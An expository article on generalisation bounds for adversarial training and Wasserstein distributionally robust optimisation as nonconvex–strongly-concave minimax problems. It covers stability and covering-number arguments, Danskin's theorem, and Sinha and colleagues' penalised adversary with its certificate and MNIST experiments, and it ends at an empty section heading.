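# Generalisation bounds for adversarially and distributionally robust learning as nonconvex–strongly-concave minimax problems

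## Robust training as a minimax problem

A machine-learning model is robust if its error stays low when its inputs, or the population they come from, shift away from the training data. Adversarial training and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) are two ways of training for robustness. Adversarial training alters each training input to raise the model's loss, a measure of its error, and trains the model on the altered inputs. The alterations are either limited or penalised. DRO trains the model against the worst-case data distribution, which is either restricted to a set around the observed distribution or penalised for its distance from it. Both are minimax problems, in which the model's parameters minimise a quantity that a second set of variables maximises. The literature calls the maximising side the adversary, even when nobody is attacking the model.

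Minimax formulations of robustness are older than machine learning. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trace them to the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace DRO to statistics, operations research and control theory.

A model trained to withstand an adversary on a sample can still fail against it on new data. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes robustness on new data as harder to achieve than ordinary accuracy on new data, and attributes much of the difficulty to robust overfitting, in which the model becomes more robust on its training sample but less robust on other data. Researchers therefore want theorems that bound the gap between robustness on the training sample and robustness on new data, and want to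 know how fast that gap shrinks as the sample grows.

### The two problems in one notation

Let w stand for the model's d parameters and z for one data example, such as an image x with its label y. Mądry and colleagues train a classifier by solving

min_w E[ max_{v ∈ V} loss(w; x + v, y) ],

where E is the average over the data distribution, v is the change to the image and V is the set of changes open to the adversary. In their experiments no pixel could change by more than a fixed amount. Their best network for handwritten digits kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks in their tests; on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figure was 46%.

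DRO puts the maximum outside the average:

min_w max_{Q ∈ U} E_Q[ loss(w; z) ].

Here U is the ambiguity set, which Kuhn and colleagues define as a family of distributions consistent with the available information. The penalised version replaces this set with a penalty on distance from the observed distribution P. The adversary may pick any distribution Q and maximises E_Q[loss(w; z)] − λ·D(Q, P), where D measures distance and λ > 0 is the penalty weight.

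A single function f(w, v; z) covers all of these. In adversarial training it is loss(w; x + v, y). In DRO the variable v describes the distribution Q. If U holds all mixtures of k known distributions, v is a list of k weights and z collects one example from each distribution; if the adversary builds Q by moving data examples about, v is the new position of one example. For a sample S of n examples z_1, …, z_n, define the population average and the sample average

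F(w, v) = E[ f(w, v; z) ],  F_S(w, v) = (1/n) Σ f(w, v; z_i).

### A shared adversary and a per-example adversary

Some adversaries must settle on one v for all the data. The mixture weights are of this kind, since a weight applies to a whole distribution at once. For such a shared adversary the robust risk R and the empirical robust risk R_S are

R(w) = max_v F(w, v),  R_S(w) = max_v F_S(w, v).

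In adversarial training the adversary picks a separate v for each example, after seeing it. Write φ(w; z) = max_v f(w, v; z) for the maximal loss on one example. For this per-example adversary,

R(w) = E[ φ(w; z) ],  R_S(w) = (1/n) Σ φ(w; z_i).

In both cases the generalisation gap is R(w) − R_S(w), where w is the result of training on S. Most theorems bound its average over random samples and any randomness in the training algorithm. The robust risk is the empirical robust risk plus the gap, so a small gap means a low robust risk only if the empirical robust risk is also low. For example, a model that ignores its input has almost no gap but can still have a high robust risk.

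The per-example adversary has a property on which much of the theory rests: the maximum and the average can change places. To see why, treat the adversary's whole plan as one object, a rule that assigns a change v(z) to every possible example z. Under any rule, f(w, v(z); z) is at most φ(w; z) for each z, so the average under the rule is at most E[φ(w; z)]. The rule that picks the best v for every z reaches that value. Therefore

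max over rules of E[ f(w, v(z); z) ] = E[ max_v f(w, v; z) ].

*What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?* (Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument by treating v as an infinitely long vector with one component per possible example. Each component affects the loss only at its own example, so the adversary can optimise each one separately.

A shared adversary lacks this freedom, so in general we can say only that the maximum of the average is at most the average of the maxima. The difference can be large even in a well-behaved problem. Take f = zv − v²/2, with no model, and let z be +1 or −1 equally often. The two values of zv cancel, so the average of f over z is −v²/2, which has a maximum of 0 at v = 0. An adversary that sees z first picks v = z and obtains 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 every time, so the average of the maxima is 1/2.

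The exchange turns robust training against a per-example adversary into ordinary loss minimisation, with φ in place of the usual loss. Any theorem about ordinary minimisation then applies if φ meets its conditions. With a shared adversary, R_S is no longer an average of independent terms, so those theorems do not apply directly.

### Slope, bend and curvature

The conditions in question concern how quickly f and its gradient ∇f can change. The function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant G if, for every example z and all pairs (w, v) and (w′, v′),

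|f(w, v; z) − f(w′, v′; z)| ≤ G( ‖w − w′‖ + ‖v − v′‖ ).

It is smooth with constant L if its gradient obeys the same kind of limit:

‖∇f(w, v; z) − ∇f(w′, v′; z)‖ ≤ L( ‖w − w′‖ + ‖v − v′‖ ).

So G caps the slope of f and L caps how sharply f can bend. Strong concavity with constant μ > 0 puts a floor under the bending, in the adversary's variable only. For all v and v′,

f(w, v′; z) ≤ f(w, v; z) + ⟨∇_v f(w, v; z), v′ − v⟩ − (μ/2)‖v′ − v‖²,

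where ∇_v is the gradient in v and the angle brackets are the inner product. Seen from any point, in other words, f falls below its own tangent plane at least as fast as a parabola of curvature μ. With μ = 0 the inequality is plain concavity, which allows flat stretches. The condition number κ = L/μ compares the most bending with the least. It is never below 1, and it is large when the adversary's problem is nearly flat in some direction. Averages of f, such as F and F_S, inherit all of these constants.

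The maximal loss φ inherits G without any concavity. If v₁ is a best answer at w₁, then φ(w₁; z) = f(w₁, v₁; z), while φ(w₂; z) is at least f(w₂, v₁; z). Hence

φ(w₁; z) − φ(w₂; z) ≤ f(w₁, v₁; z) − f(w₂, v₁; z) ≤ G‖w₁ − w₂‖,

and the same holds with w₁ and w₂ swapped. The step is short, but it supplies every later argument that needs the robust loss to change slowly with the model.

Proofs of generalisation often also assume that the maximal loss φ(w; z) is bounded, meaning that it stays in a fixed interval, such as [0, 1], for every model and every example. A classifier's error rate satisfies this assumption, but cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does not, because it grows without limit as the model's probability for the correct label approaches zero.

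Some of these assumptions are more restrictive than others. A strongly concave function grows steeper the further v lies from its maximum, so the slope bound G and strong concavity with constant μ can both hold only if the adversary's set V is bounded. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization Bounds of Nonconvex-(Strongly)-Concave Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, therefore assume bounded sets for both w and v. Smoothness fails for networks built from ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero. The slope bound is the easiest to weaken. Zeng, Lei and Ying (2026), in *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, replace the worst-case G with a limit on the average squared gradient over the training examples, but they also require smoothness.

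### What strong concavity buys

Strong concavity gives the adversary's problem a single maximiser, which varies continuously with the model. Both facts have short proofs, given here for F and a convex set V.

The maximiser of F(w, ·) is unique, and we write v⋆(w) for it. If two different points v₁ and v₂ both maximised F(w, ·), then by strong concavity the value of F at their midpoint would be higher by at least (μ/8)‖v₁ − v₂‖², so neither point would be a maximiser.

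Now compare two models w₁ and w₂, with best answers v₁ = v⋆(w₁) and v₂ = v⋆(w₂). At a maximum no allowed direction leads uphill, so a move from v₁ towards v₂ cannot raise F(w₁, ·), and a move from v₂ towards v₁ cannot raise F(w₂, ·):

⟨v₂ − v₁, ∇_v F(w₁, v₁)⟩ ≤ 0 and ⟨v₁ − v₂, ∇_v F(w₂, v₂)⟩ ≤ 0.

Strong concavity of F(w₁, ·) gives a third inequality:

⟨v₂ − v₁, ∇_v F(w₁, v₂) − ∇_v F(w₁, v₁)⟩ ≤ −μ‖v₂ − v₁‖².

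Add all three. The terms with ∇_v F(w₁, v₁) cancel, and smoothness limits what remains:

μ‖v₂ − v₁‖² ≤ ⟨v₂ − v₁, ∇_v F(w₂, v₂) − ∇_v F(w₁, v₂)⟩ ≤ L‖v₂ − v₁‖·‖w₂ − w₁‖.

Dividing by μ‖v₂ − v₁‖ leaves ‖v₂ − v₁‖ ≤ κ‖w₂ − w₁‖. The best answer is κ-Lipschitz in w.

The payoff concerns the primal function, which is the objective as a function of w alone after the adversary has maximised over v. For F it is the robust risk R(w) = max_v F(w, v) of a shared adversary. A maximum of smooth functions is usually not smooth. Danskin's theorem, which John Danskin published in 1967, covers the case of a unique maximiser: the primal function is then differentiable, and its gradient is

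∇R(w) = ∇_w F(w, v⋆(w)).

To differentiate R, one can therefore hold the adversary's answer fixed. The answer does move when w moves, but near a maximum a small move in v changes F only to second order. Combining the formula with smoothness and the bound on v⋆ gives

‖∇R(w₁) − ∇R(w₂)‖ ≤ L( ‖w₁ − w₂‖ + ‖v₁ − v₂‖ ) ≤ L(1 + κ)‖w₁ − w₂‖,

so the primal function is smooth with constant L(1 + κ). Zhang, Hu and colleagues state the constant in this form, while Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, whose proof the steps above follow, round it up to 2κL. Applied to f at a single example, the argument shows that φ(·; z) has the same smoothness, and so has its average, the robust risk of a per-example adversary.

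A one-dimensional case shows the role of κ. Let F(w, v) = wv with v between −1 and 1. The adversary chooses v = 1 when w is positive and v = −1 when w is negative, so its choice jumps at w = 0, and the primal function |w| has a kink there. Subtracting (μ/2)v² from F, with μ at most 1, changes the adversary's choice to w/μ when |w| ≤ μ. In that range the primal function becomes w²/(2μ), a parabola with curvature 1/μ that rounds off the kink. Here L = √(1 + μ²), so κ = √(1 + μ²)/μ, which is close to 1/μ when μ is small. As μ decreases, the rounded part gets narrower and bends more sharply. The example also shows how penalising the adversary's moves can create strong concavity.

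For neural networks without such a penalty, the assumption of strong concavity is doubtful, and *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) calls it strong in practice. Mądry and colleagues probed the adversary's problem by starting an attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The attacks ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. Many different perturbations were therefore nearly equally good for the adversary, whereas the κ-Lipschitz argument needs a unique best one.

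### Why the model side is nonconvex

The objective is convex in w if the loss at the midpoint between two models never exceeds the average of their losses. This condition fails for neural networks when two layers of weights multiply each other. For example, suppose a network with two weights a and b maps the input 1 to the output ab, with target 1 and loss (ab − 1)². The models (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss 0, but their midpoint (0, 0) has loss 1. The robust problem is therefore also nonconvex in general, since it reduces to the ordinary one when V contains only the point 0.

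Lin and colleagues point out that, when the objective is nonconvex in w, no method can in general find a reasonable approximation to the global minimum of the primal function R. They instead look for an ε-stationary point, a w at which ‖∇R(w)‖ ≤ ε. This requires R to have a gradient, which is another reason to want strong concavity in v. Without any concavity in v, the problem is harder still. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 result of Daskalakis and co-workers that, for smooth objectives that are neither convex in w nor concave in v, even deciding whether an approximate minimax point exists is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The combination that theorists study most, nonconvex in w and strongly concave in v, is a compromise that allows for the nonconvexity of neural networks while keeping the adversary's problem tractable.

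### Two routes to a bound

Uniform convergence bounds the gap for all models at once, so the bound holds for whichever model training picks. For a single model fixed before anyone looks at the data, and a per-example adversary with maximal loss between 0 and 1, the empirical robust risk is an average of n independent numbers. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, it lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the robust risk with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, that is 0.014. Covering N models at once replaces 2/δ with 2N/δ, so a million models raise the figure only to 0.030. A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, but Lipschitz continuity makes a finite grid sufficient. If every w lies within a distance r of some grid point, its gap differs from that of the grid point by at most 2Gr. The number of grid points grows like (1/r)^d, and its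 logarithm like d·ln(1/r), so the bound on the gap has order √(d/n) up to logarithms. The dependence on d is a weakness because modern networks often have more parameters than training examples. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that in deep learning such bounds can become vacuous and can even increase with the size of the dataset. With a shared adversary, the proof must also control the distance between the best v for the sample and the best v for the population.

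Algorithmic stability looks at one training algorithm A and asks how much its output moves when a single training example changes. Call A ε-stable if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example, the models A(S) and A(S′) lie within ε of each other on average over the algorithm's randomness. For a per-example adversary the link to the gap takes three steps. Let z′ be a fresh example, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample S with z′ in place of z_i. First, the expected robust risk of A(S) is E[φ(A(S); z′)], because z′ played no part in training. Second, z_i and z′ have the same distribution, so swapping their names changes nothing on average, and E[φ(A(S); z_i)] = E[φ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′)]. Third, subtract and use the Lipschitz continuity of φ:

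expected gap = (1/n) Σ E[ φ(A(S); z′) − φ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′) ] ≤ Gε.

This step does not involve the dimension d, and it does not assume strong concavity or a bounded maximal loss. Strong concavity is used to show that a particular algorithm is stable, because the resulting smoothness of φ limits how far a single gradient step can drive two nearby models apart. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) extended the method to minimax problems, with a definition of stability that measures the change in the loss instead of the distance between the models. The drawback of this method is that each algorithm needs its own analysis.

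### Reading a rate

Theorems of both kinds usually end in a power of n. The exponent determines how much more data a training run needs for the bound on the gap to shrink:

| Bound shrinks like | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 2 times as much | 10 times as much |
| 1/√n | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| n^(−1/4) | 16 times as much | 10,000 times as much |

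Rates of 1/n, 1/√n and n^(-1/4) all appear in the minimax literature, under increasingly weak assumptions or for harder targets. Farnia and Ozdaglar obtain 1/n when the objective is strongly convex in w and strongly concave in v. Zeng and colleagues obtain 1/√n when it is only convex in w and concave in v, but their result bounds the excess risk, which adds optimisation error to the generalisation gap. For nonconvex models, Zhang, Hu and colleagues bound the difference between the sample and population gradients. Their uniform bound is of order κ√(d/n) when the adversary's problem is strongly concave and (d/n)^(1/4) when it is only concave, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound therefore takes 4 times as much data with strong concavity and 16 times as much without it.

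A bound's rate in n omits the factors that multiply it, such as κ in κ√(d/n), where doubling κ cancels the benefit of four times as much data. Stability bounds often contain the number of training steps T, which tends to grow with the sample. Suppose a bound is proportional to T/n and training passes over the data ten times, one example per step. Then T/n is 10 at every sample size, so more data does not improve the bound. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (2021) accordingly pairs its risk bounds for convex–concave problems with a rule for stopping early.

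## Adversarial training with a price on perturbations

In the one-dimensional example above, subtracting a penalty on v made F(w, v) = wv strongly concave in v. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses the same effect to train neural networks. The adversary may change a training example by any amount, but it incurs a penalty, weighted by γ, that grows with the change. If γ is large enough, the objective is strongly concave in the perturbation by construction, so the adversary has a single best answer, which gradient ascent finds quickly. But a large γ also keeps the perturbations small, and it is hard to find a value that satisfies the theory and still makes a network noticeably more robust.

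### The Wasserstein distance

Let c(v, z) be the cost of changing the example z into v. A convenient choice is c(v, z) = ½‖v − z‖² for changes to the input, with an infinite cost for changes to the label. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions Q and P is the lowest average cost of turning P into Q:

W(Q, P) = min_M E_M[ c(v, z) ].

The minimum runs over all couplings M, which are joint distributions of pairs (v, z) in which v has distribution Q and z has distribution P. A coupling is a transport plan, since it specifies how much probability goes from each z to each v. Suppose P puts probability ½ on each of the numbers 0 and 1, and Q puts ½ on each of 0.2 and 1. The cheapest plan moves the first half by 0.2 and leaves the second half alone, so W = ½ · ½ · 0.2² = 0.01. Sending 0 to 1 and 1 to 0.2 also turns P into Q, but it costs 0.41. (With this squared cost, W is half the square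 of the standard Wasserstein-2 distance. The robustness literature uses the name for both.)

Many other distance measures compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, so an adversary limited by one of them can do little more than reweight the training examples. An adversary limited by the Wasserstein distance can also create new inputs, as an attacker on an image classifier does.

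### From distributions to single examples

The penalised problem, with γ in place of the weight λ used earlier, is

min_w max_Q { E_Q[ loss(w; v) ] − γ·W(Q, P) }.

The adversary here seems to face a much harder task than in adversarial training, because it chooses a whole distribution. Duality removes the difficulty. Since W is a minimum over couplings, −γW is a maximum over couplings, and the adversary's problem becomes

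max over Q and M of E_M[ loss(w; v) − γ·c(v, z) ].

Define the maximal loss on one example as

φ_γ(w; z) = max_v { loss(w; v) − γ·c(v, z) }.

The best coupling sends each z to its own best v. Maximum and average therefore change places, as they did for the per-example adversary in the previous section:

max_Q { E_Q[ loss(w; v) ] − γ·W(Q, P) } = E_P[ φ_γ(w; z) ].

An adversary that is penalised for shifting the distribution is thus equivalent to one that perturbs each example separately. In the common notation, the objective is f(w, v; z) = loss(w; v) − γ·c(v, z).

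A second identity connects the price to a fixed limit ρ on the distance:

max_{W(Q,P) ≤ ρ} E_Q[ loss(w; v) ] = min_{γ ≥ 0} { γρ + E_P[ φ_γ(w; z) ] }.

One direction is easy to prove. If Q is within distance ρ of P, then γ(ρ − W(Q, P)) is nonnegative, so E_Q[loss] is at most E_Q[loss] + γ(ρ − W(Q, P)). This sum equals γρ plus the penalised objective, so it is at most γρ + E_P[φ_γ]. The other direction requires convex duality in the space of distributions, and Sinha and colleagues credit the general result to Blanchet and Murthy (2016).

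Each limit ρ therefore corresponds to a penalty γ that depends on the model. Sinha and colleagues fix γ and let ρ vary. At the same γ, a model whose loss is less sensitive to its input then receives smaller perturbations than a more sensitive model.

### Why a high price makes the adversary's problem easy

Let L₀ be the smoothness constant of the loss on its own, without the penalty. Smoothness limits how fast the loss can curve upwards in the input:

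loss(w; v′) ≤ loss(w; v) + ⟨∇_v loss(w; v), v′ − v⟩ + (L₀/2)‖v′ − v‖².

The penalty term −(γ/2)‖v − z‖² curves downwards by exactly γ. Adding the two gives the definition of strong concavity for f, with

μ = γ − L₀.

For γ > L₀ the adversary's best answer v⋆(w; z) is unique. Sinha and colleagues show that it moves by at most L₀/(γ − L₀) per unit of change in w, and that φ_γ is smooth in w with constant

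L₀ + L₀²/(γ − L₀) = L₀·γ/(γ − L₀).

This is a tighter form of the constant L(1 + κ) from the previous section, because the penalty does not involve w. The robust loss can have twice the curvature of the ordinary loss at γ = 2L₀, and eleven times the curvature at γ = 1.1L₀.

Linear regression with one weight makes this concrete. The model predicts wx, its residual is r = wx − y, and its loss is r²/2. If the adversary moves x by δ, the residual becomes r + wδ, and the adversary maximises

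½(r + wδ)² − (γ/2)δ².

The second derivative in δ is w² − γ, so the problem is strongly concave with μ = γ − w² when γ > w². Setting the first derivative to zero gives δ = wr/(γ − w²), and substituting this back gives a maximal loss of

φ_γ = (r²/2)·γ/(γ − w²).

Take w = 1 and r = 0.5, for which the clean loss is 0.125:

| Price γ | Change δ | μ | κ is at least | Maximal loss φ_γ | Loss at the changed input |
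|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.056 | 9 | 1.1 | 0.139 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 11 | 1.375 | 15.125 |

The κ column covers all models with |w| ≤ 1. Over this range, the downward curvature in δ falls from γ at w = 0 to γ − 1 at |w| = 1, so L ≥ γ and κ ≥ γ/(γ − 1). At γ = 10 the adversary's problem is almost perfectly conditioned, but the adversary has little effect. Lowering γ to 1.1 makes the adversary powerful and its problem nearly flat.

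The change δ is proportional to r, so the adversary makes the largest changes to the examples that the model already gets most wrong. An attack within a norm ball, by contrast, has the same limit for every example. The formula also breaks down at γ = w². With γ = 1.1, raising w from 1 to 1.05 makes w² larger than γ, and the maximal loss becomes infinite. A value of γ that keeps the maximal loss finite for one model can thus be too small for a slightly different model, and the maximal squared loss has no bound unless something else limits the inputs.

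To train a network, Sinha and colleagues draw one example, run gradient ascent on v from the unperturbed input, and then take one gradient step in w at the resulting v. This is close to SGDmax, which solves the adversary's problem fully before each update to the model. Their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

The loss may be nonconvex in w, so their convergence theorem concerns stationary points. In a revision of 2020, which Riccardo Volpi joined as an author, Sinha and colleagues give it in this form: if each ascent ends within ε of the adversary's maximum, then after T steps, with a suitable step size and T large enough,

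average of E‖∇R(w_t)‖² ≤ 4σ√(L_φ·Δ/T) + 4L₀²ε/(γ − L₀).

L_φ is the smoothness constant of φ_γ, σ² bounds the variance of the gradient, and Δ is the gap between the starting risk and its minimum. The first term shrinks as training goes on, but the second does not, and it is larger when μ is small. R is the risk under the distribution from which the examples are drawn. If training repeatedly draws from a fixed sample, the theorem applies to the empirical robust risk, and extending the result to new data requires a separate argument.

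### The generalisation theorem and the certificate

For that step Sinha and colleagues assume that |loss(w; z)| ≤ M for every model and every example. Their theorem then gives, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), for all models w and all ρ ≥ 0 at once,

max_{W(Q,P) ≤ ρ} E_Q[ loss(w; z) ] ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σ φ_γ(w; z_i) + ε_n(t).

The left side is the worst expected loss under any distribution within ρ of the true one. The first two terms on the right depend only on the model and the training sample. The error term is

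ε_n(t) = b₁·(M/√n)·∫₀¹ √(ln N(Mu)) du + b₂·M·√(t/n),

where b₁ and b₂ are numerical constants. N(s) is a covering number: the size of the smallest collection of functions such that every model's loss lies within s of some member at every possible example. (Sinha and colleagues print the first part with √M in place of M and with an extra factor γ. The proof below gives M and no γ, which also agrees with a change of units in the loss. They state the result for all γ at once as well, although the argument treats γ as fixed.)

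Lipschitz continuity turns the covering number into a count of parameters. Suppose the loss changes by at most G per unit of change in w, the models lie in a set of diameter D, and some reference model has a loss of at most M₀ on every example. Then M = GD + M₀ will do, and ln N(s) ≤ d·ln(1 + GD/s). The error term becomes

ε_n(t) of order M√(d/n) + M√(t/n).

The theorem also yields a certificate, a number that one can compute after training and that bounds the risk on perturbed data. Let v_i be the adversary's best answer to the training example z_i, and let

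ρ̂(w) = (1/n) Σ c(v_i, z_i)

be the average cost of its changes, before multiplication by γ. Setting ρ = ρ̂(w) adds back exactly what the penalty had subtracted, and the first two terms on the right of the theorem become (1/n) Σ loss(w; v_i). The average loss on the perturbed training examples, plus ε_n(t), therefore bounds the expected loss under every distribution within ρ̂(w) of the true one.

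At this radius the certificate equals the exact worst case around the sample, apart from ε_n(t), but at other radii it is looser. In the regression example with γ = 2, the adversary moves x by 0.5, so the radius is ½ · 0.5² = 0.125. The certificate is 0.25 + 2 · 0.125 = 0.5, which matches the loss at the changed input. For a radius of 0.5, the same γ gives a certificate of 0.25 + 2 · 0.5 = 1.25, but the highest loss the adversary can reach is 1.125, by moving x by 1.

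### How the proof works

By duality, for every Q within ρ of P, the expected loss under Q is at most γρ + E_P[φ_γ(w; z)]. This step needs no probabilistic argument. The next step is to replace the average over P with the average over the sample, for all models at once. Let Δ_S be the largest amount, over all w, by which the average over P exceeds the average over the sample.

Δ_S stays close to its mean because φ_γ is bounded. The adversary can leave an example unchanged without penalty, so φ_γ is at least the loss and hence at least −M. The penalty is never negative, so φ_γ is at most M. Replacing one training example therefore changes the sample average by at most 2M/n for every model, so it changes Δ_S by at most the same amount. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function whose value changes by a bounded amount when one example is replaced, implies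 that Δ_S exceeds its mean by at most M√(2t/n) with probability at least 1 − e^(−t).

The covering number bounds the mean itself. If the losses of two models differ by at most s at every example, their maximal losses also differ by at most s, because both maximisations are over the same v with the same penalty. A cover that approximates all the losses to within s therefore gives a cover of the same size for the maximal losses, even though the adversary chooses from an infinite-dimensional set of distributions. A standard argument then combines covers at finer and finer scales, which produces the integral in ε_n(t) and avoids the logarithmic factor that a cover at a single scale would leave.

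Another way to prove such a bound is to draw a ball around the sample large enough to contain the true distribution. Sinha and colleagues point out that a sample may approach the true distribution very slowly in Wasserstein distance, even when the inputs have only moderate dimension. Covering the models instead of the distributions avoids this problem.

None of these steps uses strong concavity, so the theorem holds for any γ and for networks with nonsmooth activations. Strong concavity matters for computing the certificate, because φ_γ is a global maximum and gradient ascent may otherwise stop at a lower local maximum. The computed φ_γ is then too small, and the certificate can be lower than the true worst-case loss.

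Another of their theorems does use strong concavity in its proof. It bounds the difference between ρ̂(w) on the sample and its population value, again at the rate √(d/n), for examples in a bounded set and under mild conditions on the cost or the loss. The adversary's best response v⋆ moves by at most L₀/μ per unit change in w, so the cost of its perturbations is Lipschitz in w, and the grid argument from the previous section completes the proof. A small μ requires a finer grid, but this weakens the bound only slightly, adding a term of order d·ln(1/μ) under the root.

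The dimension d has a larger effect on the error term. For a network with as many parameters as training examples, √(d/n) is 1 and the error term is of the order of M, the largest possible loss. Sinha and colleagues omit ε_n(t) when they plot their certificate, and concede that the bound may be too large for security-critical uses. They suggest replacing the covering numbers with finer measures of complexity, such as bounds based on a classifier's margin. Research on guarantees for Wasserstein problems continues. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) addresses robust overfitting, and *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) covers a wider family of distances.

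Their more practical suggestion is to apply duality to a test set. For any γ, the quantity γρ plus the average of φ_γ over the test examples bounds the worst loss on that test set at radius ρ. This bound has no error term and does not depend on d, but it covers only the test examples and again requires the true maximum for each of them.

### Experiments at moderate prices

Sinha and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with three forms of adversarial training: a single gradient step on the input, several such steps, and the projected gradient method of Mądry and colleagues. The cost function in these experiments was ‖v − z‖², without the factor ½, so γ there corresponds to 2γ in the formulas above. To make the comparison fair, they set the perturbation limit of the other adversarial methods to √ρ̂, where ρ̂ is the average cost of the perturbations their own method produced.

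A toy problem with points in the plane shows the effect of smoothness. Each point is labelled by whether it lies inside a circle, and 70% do. The network had two hidden layers, with four and two units, and used either ReLUs or ELUs, which are smoother because they replace the flat half of the ReLU with an exponential curve. With γ = 2 and ELUs, the adversary's problem was strongly concave over the training data, and the learned boundary was symmetric and lay further out than under ordinary training. With ReLUs, the boundary also moved outwards but stayed lopsided.

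On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained a small convolutional network with ELUs at γ of about 0.37. All the methods classified more than 99% of the clean test images correctly. Under 15-step projected gradient attacks, every adversarially trained network made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and theirs made the fewest, whether the attack limited the Euclidean length of the change or the change to each pixel. When they halved γ, the differences between the methods became less apparent. Against large attacks, networks trained by other methods with a per-pixel limit did better than theirs.

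The theory only partly covers this experiment. At γ of about 0.37, the adversary's problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, but at half that value, strong concavity failed for more than 10%. Sinha and colleagues propose testing for strong concavity by computing second derivatives at each training example. This test is approximate because a function can curve downwards at one point and upwards nearby.

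They also tried the idea outside classification, on a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright for up to 400 steps. The robust controller was trained against small adversarial changes to the pole's next state. Over 1,000 trials in the original environment, the ordinary controller lasted 399.7 steps on average and the robust one 400.0. With a pole of twice the mass, the averages were 150.1 and 334.0, and with gravity five times as strong, they were 189.8 and 398.5. Training against the adversary evidently prepared the controller for physical changes it had not encountered, although the generalisation theorem does not cover this setting.

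### How small the guaranteed perturbations are

If the loss has slope at most G in the input, moving an example from z to v raises the loss by at most G‖v − z‖. The penalty used in the experiments is γ‖v − z‖², so the adversary never moves an example further than G/γ. The guarantees require γ to be larger than the smoothness constant, so the γ needed for a real network depends on how large that constant is.

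Sinha and colleagues derive an upper bound on it from the weights. Let a_j be the product of the norms of the first j weight matrices, where the norm is the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For a classifier with K layers of ELUs and cross-entropy loss, the smoothness constant in the input is at most

√2·a_K·(a_1 + … + a_K) + a_K².

With three layers, this is about 222 if each layer has norm 2 and about 43,000 if each has norm 5, so the bound grows very quickly with the size of the weights and with depth.

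In an appendix they trained MNIST networks at prices on both sides of the bound and attacked them by changing each pixel by up to 0.05 or 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the networks also had a strong penalty on large weights, to bring the bound down:

| Network | γ | Bound on smoothness | Error, clean images | Error, change of 0.05 | Error, change of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 1,970,000 | 1.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
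| Priced adversary | 1 | 1,230,000 | 1.5% | 11.2% | 48.4% |
| Priced adversary | 100 | 1,810,000 | 1.5% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Priced adversary | 10,000,000 | 1,970,000 | 1.5% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Ordinary training, small weights | – | 576 | 11.7% | 43.3% | 85.2% |
| Priced adversary, small weights | 1 | 587 | 11.7% | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Priced adversary, small weights | 1,000 | 804 | 11.5% | 43.6% | 84.6% |

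The method helps a great deal at γ = 1, which is less than a millionth of the bound. When γ satisfies the bound, the network is no more robust than an ordinary one, because the perturbed images are almost identical to the originals. The slope of the loss in the input is at most √2·a_K, and a_K² is at most the bound, so G is below 2,000 for the first network. Setting γ at the bound therefore limits every change to a Euclidean length of about 0.001, while the average MNIST image has a length of 9.21. Penalising large weights lowers the bound by a factor of more than 2,000 but raises the clean error to nearly 12%. Sinha and colleagues report that they could not easily find a network with γ above the bound, a clean error below 10% and a noticeable gain in robustness.

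These results are evidence against the bound more than against the method. The bound multiplies worst cases across layers, and the true curvature near the data may be far lower, as the 98% figure at γ of about 0.37 suggests. But the guarantee has to rely on this loose bound because it is the one that has been proven. The same problem arose with ResNet-50, a much larger network, on Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 breeds. The bound was useless for the whole network, so Sinha and colleagues perturbed the features extracted by a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained only a small smooth classifier on them. The bound for that classifier was 822.5, and they chose γ = 100,000. When they instead trained the whole network on perturbed pixels with γ = 1, the method was competitive with the other forms of adversarial training but had no guarantee.

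They conclude that the method provably guards against small perturbations but is only a heuristic for large ones. Changes that look harmless to a person can be large in this sense. Darkening every pixel of an average MNIST image by a tenth moves it by 0.92, about 900 times the limit of 0.001 above. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) used changes of this kind to attack several defences, including this one. It scaled and shifted images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

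### Why ReLU networks fall outside the theory

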